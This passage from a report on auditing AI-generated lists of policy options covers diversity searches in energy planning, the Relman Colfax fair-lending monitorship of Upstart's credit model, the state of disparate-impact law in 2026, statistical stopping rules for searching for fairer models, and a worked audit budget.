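Later evidence suggests that such extra costs can come with benefits. Jaxa-Rozen, Wen and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Electricity market governance and the historical performance of electricity transitions*, made similar comparisons for 31 European countries from 1990 to 2019. Relative to the cheapest plans, countries that opened their electricity markets earlier had higher costs on average, but lower emissions per unit of electricity and more new renewable power. The extra cost wasn't always necessary, since countries that opened their markets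 late and strongly supported renewable power had the lowest relative costs and emissions.

These comparisons make it hard to choose a slack in advance. Schricker and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fossas-Tenas, Wen and Trutnevyte in which European electricity systems deviated from the cheapest plan by more than 40% over 30 years. They recommend exploring several slack values and then deciding whether the extra variety is worth the extra cost.

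### What the search can't find

The search can only change the model's variables. Trutnevyte's model took electricity demand as given, so none of its plans could include insulating homes instead of building a power station. A search of a flood model with variables for levee height and pump capacity could never produce a plan to buy out the lowest street, however large the slack. Someone would first have to think of the buyout and add a variable for it.

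The fastest methods also require options that a planner can adjust smoothly, so Schricker and colleagues left out minimum sizes and economies of scale. That may be acceptable for solar panels, but a mixture of two good flood plans can be a bad one, because a town can't build half a pumping station and a levee with a gap in it may protect no one.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as different. Suppose the model in the town's example lists northern and southern wind separately, at the same price. If one search chose northern wind, the next could switch to southern wind, and the solar plan would not appear until a later search. Units also matter, so Hajikazemi and Steinke put all their technologies on a common scale to keep those with the largest numbers from dominating the search. These choices affect the results in the same way as the matching rule in an audit of written options.

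### Extending the search to options in plain words

The same kind of search can work wherever a program can measure quality. For example, a program can measure how accurately a lending model predicts repayment and how fairly it treats applicants. Most policy options, however, are described in words, and no formula can reliably calculate their cost or value. An auditor can still reward both quality and difference by having a language model write options and a judge score them.

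One way to do this is quality-diversity search, in which the auditor draws a grid and keeps only the best option in each cell. For the flooding town, the four rows could be keeping water out, draining it away, storing it upstream and moving things out of its path. The three columns could be low, medium and high cost. The auditor asks the language model to fill the empty cells and to improve on the options in the others. If asked for a low-cost way to move something out of the water's path, the model might suggest moving the electrical substation. A minimum score for every cell keeps out ideas that are merely odd, as the cost limit does in the energy search.

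Fu and colleagues' training method, which rewards both coverage and uniqueness, is a step in this direction. But a good option that matches nothing in the reference set gets no coverage reward, so the method is better at reproducing a known range of views than at extending it.

The grid has a similar weakness. If nobody thinks to include "moving things" as a category, nothing directs the search towards options of that kind. The grid also has no equivalent of ORACLE's outer region, so a full grid doesn't show that the search has found every good option.

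The judge is another weak point. If an AI judge favors AI-written options, as Choi and colleagues' results suggest it might, a search that runs for thousands of rounds could exploit that preference and fill the grid with well-written but poor options. The town's grid has only 12 cells, though, so people can review all the final options.

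## Upstart's lending model: an outside monitor builds the missing alternative

The law firm Relman Colfax audited Upstart, an American company whose AI software assesses and prices consumer loans for banks. The firm could search for alternative lending models automatically because a program can score them.

The excluded option in this case was a different credit model, not an item on a list shown to a user. The banks and applicants could not have noticed it was missing, since it did not exist until someone built it. The case is valuable because an independent party had access to a company's data, built rivals to its model and reported publicly, which few lenders have allowed.

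### The less discriminatory alternative

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in all kinds of lending, and the Fair Housing Act forbids it in home loans. Both laws cover intentional discrimination. Regulators at the time also applied both to disparate impact, which is the harm a protected group suffers from a practice that looks neutral. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes the three steps of such a claim:

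1. The person suing shows that the practice puts a protected group at a material disadvantage.

2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay.

3. The person suing shows that another practice would serve the same need with less harm to the group. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative.

If all three steps succeed, the lender breaks the law by keeping the original practice, even if it meant no harm. An option the lender never considered can therefore determine the outcome of the case.

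### From a complaint to a monitor

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report on lenders that use education data. It concluded that they charged otherwise similar applicants more for having attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. After talks with the group and with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organization, Upstart agreed in December 2020 to let Relman Colfax test its model as a neutral monitor. Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and the statistician Bernard Siskin worked with Relman Colfax.

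Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where one minority group made up at least 80% of students had the same average as the rest. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its results don't show how much these changes helped.

The monitor's first report, in April 2021, covered the law and the history of the dispute. For the testing, Upstart supplied borrower data, its pricing software and a list of the variables its model could use. The monitor experimented on a copy of the core model, then retrained promising alternatives inside Upstart's own systems to check that the results held. The safeguards for confidential data made this much slower than an internal test. The public reports leave out the approval ratios and error rates, so outsiders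 can't check the calculations.

Lenders usually don't know the race of people who apply for personal loans. Upstart's data contained estimates based on surnames and addresses. A person with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group.

### The approval gap

Upstart's core model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early, both of which cost investors money. The pricing software turns these predictions into an interest rate. If that rate is above the maximum at every bank the applicant is eligible for, Upstart declines the application.

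The monitor measured gaps in approval with a ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.80. The monitor looked for alternatives only when the ratio was below 0.90 and chance was an unlikely explanation. The 0.90 cutoff is stricter than the 0.80 rule of thumb from employment law.

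In early 2021 the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. Hispanic applicants, Asian applicants and people aged 62 or older did better than their comparison groups. The monitor again found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants in data from the third quarter of 2021, and Upstart also found one in its own figures for early 2022.

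These ratios don't show that Upstart broke the law. The monitor deliberately made no allowance for differences in credit history, because a standard credit measure can cause a gap that another measure would avoid. In the monitor's experience, such tests of credit models commonly find a gap for at least one group. The 2021 figures also came from a single partner bank with a high maximum interest rate. A stricter bank might decline more people and have a wider gap.

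### How the monitor built its rivals

Relman Colfax (2022), in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, reported the search for alternatives. A program tried many combinations of the variables in Upstart's model, leaving out different ones each time. It also adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. After training each new version, the monitor measured its accuracy and its approval ratios. (How long and how cheaply such searches can run has since become a research subject of its own.)

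Like the energy searches, this search could change only what was already in the model. It could drop a variable but not add a new source of information, such as rent payment records. It also focused on default and did not change Upstart's pricing rules. A better alternative may have existed outside those limits.

The monitor would not recommend an alternative that was meaningfully less accurate or that failed ordinary checks on a credit model. It also would not recommend an alternative that helped one group but created or widened a significant gap for another, or made predictions for another group much less accurate. Small losses were acceptable. In one of the monitor's hypothetical cases, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98, and it passes because women remain well above the threshold.

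The data included only people whom Upstart had approved and who had taken the loan. If an earlier model had wrongly turned someone away, nothing in the data showed that the person would have repaid. Upstart's model and all its rivals were trained on the same data, so no search for alternatives could fill this gap.

### Two alternatives

The monitor discarded most of the alternatives because they were too inaccurate or did not narrow the gap enough. It then examined two in detail. The table compares them with Upstart's model.

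| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised the approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. Model 4 raised them more, bringing every group's ratio to at least 0.90. Model 2 lost less accuracy. It identified defaulters as well as the original model did at every level of risk, so its extra error perhaps came mainly from predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more of the people who would default, but wrongly flagged fewer of those who would repay.

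Either alternative would have raised Upstart's direct income, because it earns a fee for each accepted loan, but its partners would have expected less profit. Upstart could still have lost out later if those partners had taken their money elsewhere.

The profit figures are based on the assumption that Upstart's original predictions were exactly right. This makes any rival look worse, because every disagreement counts as the rival's mistake. The monitor knew the assumption was false, since the original model predicted more defaults than occurred, and treated these figures as secondary.

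The monitor concluded that Model 2 would likely have been a viable alternative and rejected Model 4 as too inaccurate. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis ended, so the finding applied to an outdated version. The monitor recommended that Upstart repeat the search on its current model and on later updates. It also did not finish checking Model 2. According to its fourth and final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), it did not test whether Model 2 would have made predictions for some group much less accurate.

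### How much accuracy an alternative may lose

The monitor and Upstart never agreed on when an alternative is accurate enough. Both accepted that a model's measured accuracy is uncertain, but they dealt with this differently.

The monitor started from the original model. Upstart tests a model by dividing its borrowers into equal groups, training the model on all but one group and measuring its errors on the group left out. It repeats this until each group has served as the test, then averages the results. The average would differ somewhat with other test groups. Its standard error, a measure of this variation, is:

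standard error = standard deviation of the results ÷ √(number of tests)

With five tests, the standard error was 10 points, so there was about a 68% chance that a new average would fall within 10 points of the old one. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it adopted the model, so the monitor argued that an alternative within the same range should also be acceptable. Model 2 was inside the range at 4.8 points, and Model 4 was outside it at 15.3.

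Upstart instead measured the difference between two models on the same test groups. An invented example shows why the methods can disagree. Higher numbers mean larger errors.

| Test group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 180 | 190 | 200 | 210 | 220 | 200 |
| Alternative | 184 | 195 | 206 | 215 | 225 | 205 |

The original's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative, which is 5 points worse, falls within the monitor's range. But the alternative is 4 to 6 points worse in every group, and the standard error of that difference is only about 0.3 points. The alternative is therefore clearly less accurate by Upstart's method.

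Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, because if a group of borrowers is hard to predict, it is hard for both models. But the method doesn't show whether the difference matters, because with enough data it would detect a loss of accuracy too small to affect anyone's profits.

The monitor wanted a way to test whether a loss in performance matters, and it ran an experiment to support its approach. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better in two of five subsets. This suggests that a modest difference in testing can nearly disappear in use. However, this was one experiment on one quarter's loans, and the monitor had used later data, including the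 2019 loans, to decide which variables to drop.

The monitor's range has its own weakness. Its width depends on how many tests someone runs, which has nothing to do with how much accuracy a lender can accept losing. With 15 tests instead of five, the range would have been closer to 5 points than 10, and Model 2 would still have passed, but only just. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow, since the extra tests reused the same borrowers.

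Upstart said that the monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would reduce accuracy unacceptably. It argued that a bank might tolerate some loss of accuracy, but that its own business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible. Upstart's rule for adopting new models supports this to some extent. It typically switches only if a new model reduces the error by at least 1 point, enough to justify the change. Model 2 would have increased the error by almost 5 points.

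Relman Colfax answered that some lenders accept larger losses than it was proposing. Developers tune the original model to maximize the chosen measure of accuracy, so a fairer alternative usually scores somewhat worse on it. If an alternative has to be equally accurate, a lender will rarely adopt one, and the testing program could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

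The courts had not settled how well a less harmful alternative must meet a lender's business need. Under the regulation then in force, a practice could be illegal if a less harmful one could meet that need "reasonably" as well. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, but one of them explained that this means comparable, not identical. The monitor knew of no decision on a case like Upstart's and accepted that a court might side with the company.

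Upstart wanted something close to dominance, as in the New York apartment audit, while the monitor allowed some slack, as energy planners do. A search can find an omitted option and measure its drawbacks, but someone still has to decide how much of one good to give up for another. The flood council would face the same problem if an auditor found a buyout that cost 4% more than the wall.

Upstart might narrow the disagreement by using an alternative model for a small random share of applicants and comparing the repayments. This test would also show what happens when the company lends to some of the people it now turns away. The results would not settle how much profit the partners should give up.

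Upstart adopted nearly everything else the monitor recommended. It now tests for disparities before every update and searches for alternatives when a ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed a search method that it considers more effective but, because of the cost, planned to use mainly when a ratio is below 0.80. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute over accuracy unresolved.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

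Federal regulators have since abandoned disparate impact, the legal theory behind the audit. In April 2025 a presidential order told agencies to stop using it. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the main lending regulation, issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that took effect on July 21, 2026. The regulation had recognized the theory since 1977, but it now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. A neutral practice still counts as discrimination if a lender designs or applies it as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, intending to treat people differently.

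The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact before the rule took effect, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. A lender that ignored an alternative like Model 2 today would therefore face little risk of enforcement by either agency.

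Upstart could still face other claims. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers, lists the remaining routes. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so borrowers can still bring these claims over home loans, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject. Some state laws also cover disparate impact, including for personal loans. Borrowers can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

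Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought the first in Washington, with Relman Colfax among its lawyers. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed the second on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Legal Defense Fund, a party to the Upstart agreement, is among the lawyers in that case. The rule remains in force while the suits continue.

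### When an agency has to answer an alternative

The first lawsuit also concerns options that outsiders raise with a government agency. Before changing a regulation, a federal agency usually has to publish its proposal and invite comments. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The plaintiffs say the agency allowed only 32 days for comments and did not answer them adequately.

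An agency must consider and respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important alternative. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had required automatic protection in new cars, which manufacturers could provide with airbags or automatic seat belts. It dropped the requirement after concluding that most manufacturers would install belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court ruled that the government should first have considered requiring airbags, which were already an option under the rule.

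The courts limit this duty. In *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with an agency that had not studied energy conservation in depth as an alternative to a nuclear plant in Michigan. Opponents of the plant had suggested conservation but had done little to support the idea. The Court held that an agency doesn't have to look for every conceivable alternative, and that outsiders who propose one must explain it well enough for the agency to examine it. In 2020, the Court faulted the government for how it ended protections for immigrants who had arrived as children, but required it to consider only alternatives within the existing policy.

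This duty is weaker than the one lenders faced under disparate-impact law. A lender had to adopt an alternative that was good enough, while an agency can usually reject even a good one if it gives adequate reasons. If the plaintiffs suing the CFPB win only because the agency failed to answer comments, it could reissue the same rule with fuller answers. A ruling that the statute itself covers disparate impact would be much harder for the agency to avoid.

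A rival list can have some legal force even though a federal agency doesn't have to follow it. Suppose an agency used an AI system to draw up options for a flood-protection rule and the system left out buyouts. A court probably wouldn't fault the agency for the omission if nobody had mentioned buyouts. But if an auditor submitted a detailed buyout plan during the comment period, the agency could still reject it but would probably have to explain why.

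## When to stop searching and what an audit costs

A search like the one for a fairer Upstart model has no natural end, because training one more model could always produce a better one. Lenders have complained about this. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a financial services blog's objection that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". The paper offers a rule for when to stop and evidence that a lender can show to a court.

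### The stopping rule

In their setup, a lender trains the same kind of model over and over. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so each version comes out slightly different. The lender discards any version that isn't accurate enough and keeps the one with the smallest gap in approval rates between two groups. It should train another model as long as:

expected reduction in the gap > γ, where γ = c ÷ b

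Here c is the cost of training one more model and b is the value of reducing the gap by one unit. If a model costs $100 and the lender values a reduction of one percentage point at $1,000, γ is 0.1 points.

The lender can't calculate the expected reduction directly, because it depends on models that don't exist yet. Hays and colleagues split it into two parts:

expected reduction = chance that the next model is better × average improvement if it is better

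They then calculate an upper limit for each part. The improvement is easy to bound because a gap can't fall below zero. A lender whose best model has a gap of 10 points can reduce it by at most 10 points.

The chance of an improvement depends on how many models the lender has already trained. If 100 models and the next one all come from the same random process, each of the 101 is equally likely to be the best, so the next one has a chance of about 1% on average. But the lender may have had bad luck so far, in which case the true chance is higher. It also looks at its results before deciding to stop, which could lead it to stop at a misleading moment. Hays and colleagues therefore use a higher ceiling that holds throughout the search:

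ceiling on the chance = 1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here t is the number of models trained and α is the accepted risk that the ceiling is ever wrong. With α at 5%, the ceiling is 44% after 10 models, 7.4% after 100 and about 1% after 1,000.

If the best gap stays at 10 points, then after 100 models the lender can expect to gain at most 10 × 0.074, or 0.74 points, from another. That is well above γ, so it can stop only after about 985 models. If it also assumes that better models are rarer than worse ones, the maximum expected gain halves and it can stop after about 450.

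In the example, this caution leads the lender to spend $98,500 on 985 models, although closing the whole gap would be worth only $10,000. This happens because the rule compares the cost and benefit of the next model, not of the whole search, and the ceilings are far above the likely gains. A lender that only wanted value for money would stop much sooner, since the extra models are there to provide the proof.

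The lender doesn't have to choose a value for b in advance and can decide after watching the ceiling fall. A court can also use the point where a lender stopped to estimate how little the lender must have valued a smaller gap.

### Sixty models

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets, which cover income (used as a lending task), employment and mortgages. For each, they trained three common types of model and measured the gap between white people and everyone else. They trained thousands of versions of each type, so they knew the true gain from another model and could compare it with the ceiling.

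After about 60 models, the true gain per new model had dropped to hundredths of a percent in every case, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. The algorithm had no access to the true gain, so it typically continued for tens of models longer. It ran even longer on the mortgage data and with logistic regression, the simplest type of model.

Retraining was worthwhile up to that point because the gap often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst versions, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. Computing was also cheap. Hays and colleagues estimate that renting computers for the final experiments, which used about 4 million models, would cost about $165.

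A real lender would pay more for an audit than these tests cost, and would probably gain less from it. The tests used samples of 3,000 people, while lenders often have records on hundreds of thousands or millions. Larger datasets make each model more expensive to train and probably make the versions more alike.

The guarantee covers only the training procedure the lender fixed in advance. The procedure can choose model types or settings at random, but the lender can't adjust it in response to earlier results. A lender could prove that more retraining is pointless and still have missed a much fairer model that uses rent payments. Hays and colleagues suggest using the proof to decide when to move on to other parts of the process, such as which data to collect. They add that a regulator could fault a firm for training a million models when a hundred would have done nearly as well, because it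 spent its effort in the wrong place.

### Why the best alternative is hard to find and a good one isn't

Random retraining is a crude way to search, so a lender might want to find the best alternative directly. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) why that can be impractical.

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into 50 types and approves or declines each type as a whole. There are 2⁵⁰ possible policies, more than a quadrillion. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any policy matches the lender's results with a smaller gap is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof links this question to the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a set add up to an exact target.

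The puzzle is much easier if an approximate answer is enough, because rounding the numbers leaves far fewer totals to check. Laufer and colleagues show that the lender's problem also has a fast method that gets as close to the best policy as the lender wants. If the law required an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, a lender that had found a policy within that amount of the best would know that no rival's model could meet the requirement.

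This result assumes that the lender knows how likely each type of applicant is to repay. Real lenders have to estimate that from past loans, and Laufer and colleagues stress that their proof doesn't cover this case. However, other researchers have found fast methods for several kinds of model.

They also tried a simple search of 100 retrained models. On the income data, it reduced the gap for all three types of model, and for one type it also made the model more useful to the lender. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, it made no significant difference.

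The search often rejected the fairest model. With one type of model on the income data, the version that looked fairest in testing was also the fairest on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. On the German data, the figure was about 1%, no better than picking one of the 100 models at random. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms for considering and rejecting a model that later turns out to be fairer. The same caution applies to a panel that screens flood options, since it will sometimes reject a good option in good faith.

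### Showing that an alternative exists

A person who sues over an unfair model usually has to prove that a better one was available, but can rarely afford to train one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating whether a better model exists instead of training one.

The claimant trains small models with different penalties for unfairness and plots each model's error against its gap. The lowest points form a frontier, which shows the smallest error for each gap. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how this frontier shifts as models and datasets grow. The claimant fits the formula to the small models and uses it to predict the frontier for a model the size of the disputed one. If the disputed model lies far from that frontier, a fairer model with no more error should exist.

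The formula has seven unknown constants, so Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough, though more would be better. With only seven results, none are left over to check the fit unless the claimant takes some constants from earlier research. Cen and colleagues trained about 300 models of each size in their own experiments.

The claimant also needs test data, a small sample of the training data, the size of the disputed model and the amount of data used to train it. Both sides should already have the test data from the earlier steps of the case, but the developer would have to supply the rest. This is much less to disclose than the model or all its data, which developers often refuse to hand over, citing trade secrecy.

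Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on artificial data, with 10,000 cases, and varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. The predicted frontiers were close to the real ones, but several sets of constants fitted about equally well and could give different predictions for a much larger model. The method also doesn't produce the fairer model, and they accept that a court might want to see one. They suggest that the estimate could at least persuade a judge to order the developer to share more.

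### When to stop collecting lists

The stopping rule also works for written options. Another rival list is worth getting if the workable options it is likely to add are worth more than it costs.

Suppose the flood council values a new workable option at $500 and a second human panel would cost $900. The council should commission the panel only if it expects more than 900 ÷ 500, or 1.8, new options. The three existing lists have 18 workable entries, three of which appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that another workable entry would be new is 3/18, or 17%. A list of seven workable entries would add about 1.2 new options, so the council should stop searching.

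This rough estimate holds only if the new panel resembles the earlier list-makers. A panel of residents from the lowest street might add more.

The $500 is a weaker point because a lender can't gain more than the whole gap, while the value of a missing option has no such limit. Scoring the options on a fixed scale would set one. If the best of 100 options from one model scored 8 out of 10, another option could add at most two points, so the expected gain would be at most 2 × 0.074, or about 0.15 points. Hays and colleagues mention a similar use, choosing the best of many random prompts. But this ceiling would apply only to options that one model generated from one request, each in a separate session.

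There is also no standard number of times to repeat a request. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts rather than menus. It had models make the same forecast several times and collected the points on which the forecasts disagreed. For college basketball games, five forecasts revealed 61% of the distinct points that nine did, and seven revealed 83%, with no sign that the total was leveling off. For questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the total leveled off at about five points. The two sets used different models and evidence, so the cause of the difference is unclear. An auditor should count the new options after each run instead of fixing the number of runs in advance.

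### Why each new find costs more

Software testers have much more experience with long searches. In fuzzing, one program gives another huge numbers of partly random inputs to see what makes it fail. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analyzed tests that covered almost 300 programs and took more than four years of computing time.

They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws. But finding more flaws in the same time takes far more machines, because each additional flaw multiplies the number needed. If one more flaw requires twice as many machines, ten more require 1,024 times as many. Early tests find the flaws that many inputs trigger, leaving only the rare ones.

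Böhme and Falk used recorded tests to calculate what would have happened on faster machines, instead of running the tests on larger sets of machines. They assumed that sharing the work added no overhead, and expected real costs to be higher. But *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that a better way of dividing the work sped up testing by a larger factor than the increase in machines, which might contradict their law.

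The law applies only to continuing the same search, which is another reason for an auditor to vary the model, prompt or panel instead of repeating one request.

A pause in discoveries doesn't show that a search is finished. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found that many projects had long quiet periods followed by bursts of new flaws, perhaps partly because the software kept changing. Testers use statistics such as Chao's to estimate what remains, but *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out that nobody can determine the true total for a real program, which makes the estimates hard to check.

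### 19,900 comparisons

An audit has four main costs: generating the lists, matching the options, reviewing their validity and repeating the work when something changes. Matching grows fastest. With n options, the number of pairs is:

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Comparing every pair takes 190 judgments for 20 options and 19,900 for 200. Kornish and Ulrich's estimate for business ideas works out to about 15 seconds per judgment, so one person would need about 83 hours to compare every pair among 200 options.

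AI can now do this step with little computing. Reber and colleagues' method would have needed about 13,000 comparisons per basketball game and more than a million per Metaculus question. They used a small model that only scores how well two texts match, and estimated that a model that writes out its judgment would need 86 times as much computing. The small model scored about 750,000 pairs in 12 hours on one graphics processor.

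An audit can also use fewer model requests by comparing several items in each one. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which comparing eight records in pairs took 13 requests, even after skipping pairs whose answers could be inferred from earlier answers. Its method instead has the model sort small sets of records into groups, then merges the groups.

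Errors are now a bigger problem than cost. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which AI models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Policy options are longer and vaguer, so accuracy would probably be lower. If a model wrongly matched 1% of the 19,900 pairs among 200 options, the 199 false matches would be enough to merge most of the list into a few meaningless groups. People should therefore check the proposed matches.

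### A worked budget

In this example budget for one question, the menu has eight options, two AI models each produce six lists of eight, and 12 specialists each write one list of eight. Including the menu, that makes 200 entries.

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 and $50. For matching, the budget uses the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs 20 cents and $1.20, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The budget's hours, pay rates and amounts of text are assumptions.

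| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 AI lists | 2,000 tokens in and 5,000 out per list | $3 |
| Specialists' lists | 12 people, 1.5 hours each, $100 an hour | $1,800 |
| AI matching | 19,900 pairs in both orders, 300 tokens in and 10 out each | $3 |
| Human check of matches | 400 pairs, 15 seconds each, $60 an hour | $100 |
| Validity review | 100 distinct options, three reviewers, three minutes each, $100 an hour | $1,500 |
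| Planning and report | 20 hours, $60 an hour | $1,200 |
| **Total** | | **$4,606** |

The AI models account for $6 of the total cost. Using a better model or running it ten times as often would hardly change the total, while specialists at $300 an hour would raise it to about $11,200. Dropping the specialists' lists would save money but leave only the models' lists, which tend to miss the same options.

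Three minutes is enough to reject a plainly unworkable option. Costing a buyout properly could take weeks, so the council should save that level of detail for the few options it is seriously considering.

Repeating the audit is much cheaper because the auditor can reuse the pooled list. Suppose the AI company updates its model and the new menu has two options that aren't on that list. Reviewing them would take 18 minutes of specialists' time and cost $30. Four hours of work on a new report would bring the total to about $270. The auditor should still collect new human lists from time to time, since laws, prices and technologies change.

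### Who should pay

Black and others argue that firms, not the people who sue them, should have to search for fairer models. The firm has the data, the skills and the computers, and it can search before anyone suffers harm. Both Laufer and colleagues and Cen and colleagues cite this argument, and Cen and colleagues add that claimants should still be able to check the result themselves.

A similar division would make sense for menus. The company that sells an AI system could pay for audits of common kinds of question, because it can spread the cost over all its customers and change the system if an audit finds a pattern. A council would pay for an audit of its major decisions. The residents of the lowest street shouldn't have to pay to find out that the menu omitted a buyout. Someone other than the company should choose its auditor, because an auditor may go easy on a company that pays its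 fees.

Towns could also save money by sharing a list. If 100 towns each ran the budgeted audit, they would spend about $460,000 in total. If they shared one pooled list and each town paid only to review it for local conditions and check its own menu, they would spend about $180,000.

### Which decisions to audit

An organization that uses AI for hundreds of menus a year can't audit them all, so it makes sense to start where an omission would do the most harm. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated a similar choice in software testing. A simple baseline used 35,925 extra test sessions to find 209 security flaws, or about 172 per flaw. A method that predicted when extra testing was needed used 11,084 sessions to find 121, or about 92 per flaw. The baseline's 88 additional flaws took about 282 extra sessions each, which may still be worthwhile if a missed flaw could do serious harm.

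To estimate how often the system leaves out something important overall, an auditor needs to check a random sample of ordinary decisions as well as the riskiest ones. Suppose a regional government gets 1,000 menus a year from an AI system, and 50 of them concern major decisions. The auditor checks all 50, plus 50 chosen at random from the other 950, and finds serious omissions in 20 of the first group and five of the second. Five in 50 is 10%, which implies serious omissions in about 95 of the 950 ordinary menus. The overall rate is therefore about (20 + 95) ÷ 1,000, or 11.5%. Pooling the two groups would give 25%, which is too high because major decisions make up half of the audited menus but only 5% of all menus. The second sample is small, so the true rate for ordinary menus could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

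The test requests should resemble the ones people make in practice. An auditor might ask for "all feasible measures to reduce flood damage in a river town". A real engineer might paste in last year's plan, mention that the mayor wants a wall and ask for a few ideas by Friday. The system could give the auditor a broad list and the engineer a narrow one, especially since models cover fewer views when the prompt reveals what the user believes. An audit that used only requests like the auditor's would then make the system look better than it is.

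The best source of test requests is the organization's own records, with names and other private details removed but the wording otherwise unchanged. The test should also give the system the tools it normally uses. If it normally searches the web, a test without web search would not measure what it leaves out in normal use.

The wording of a real request, such as the mention of the mayor's wall, could influence the panel writing the rival lists as well as the AI system. The auditor can give the panel a neutral version of the request with the same facts and limits. The AI system should answer both versions so that the auditor can tell which omissions come from the engineer's wording.
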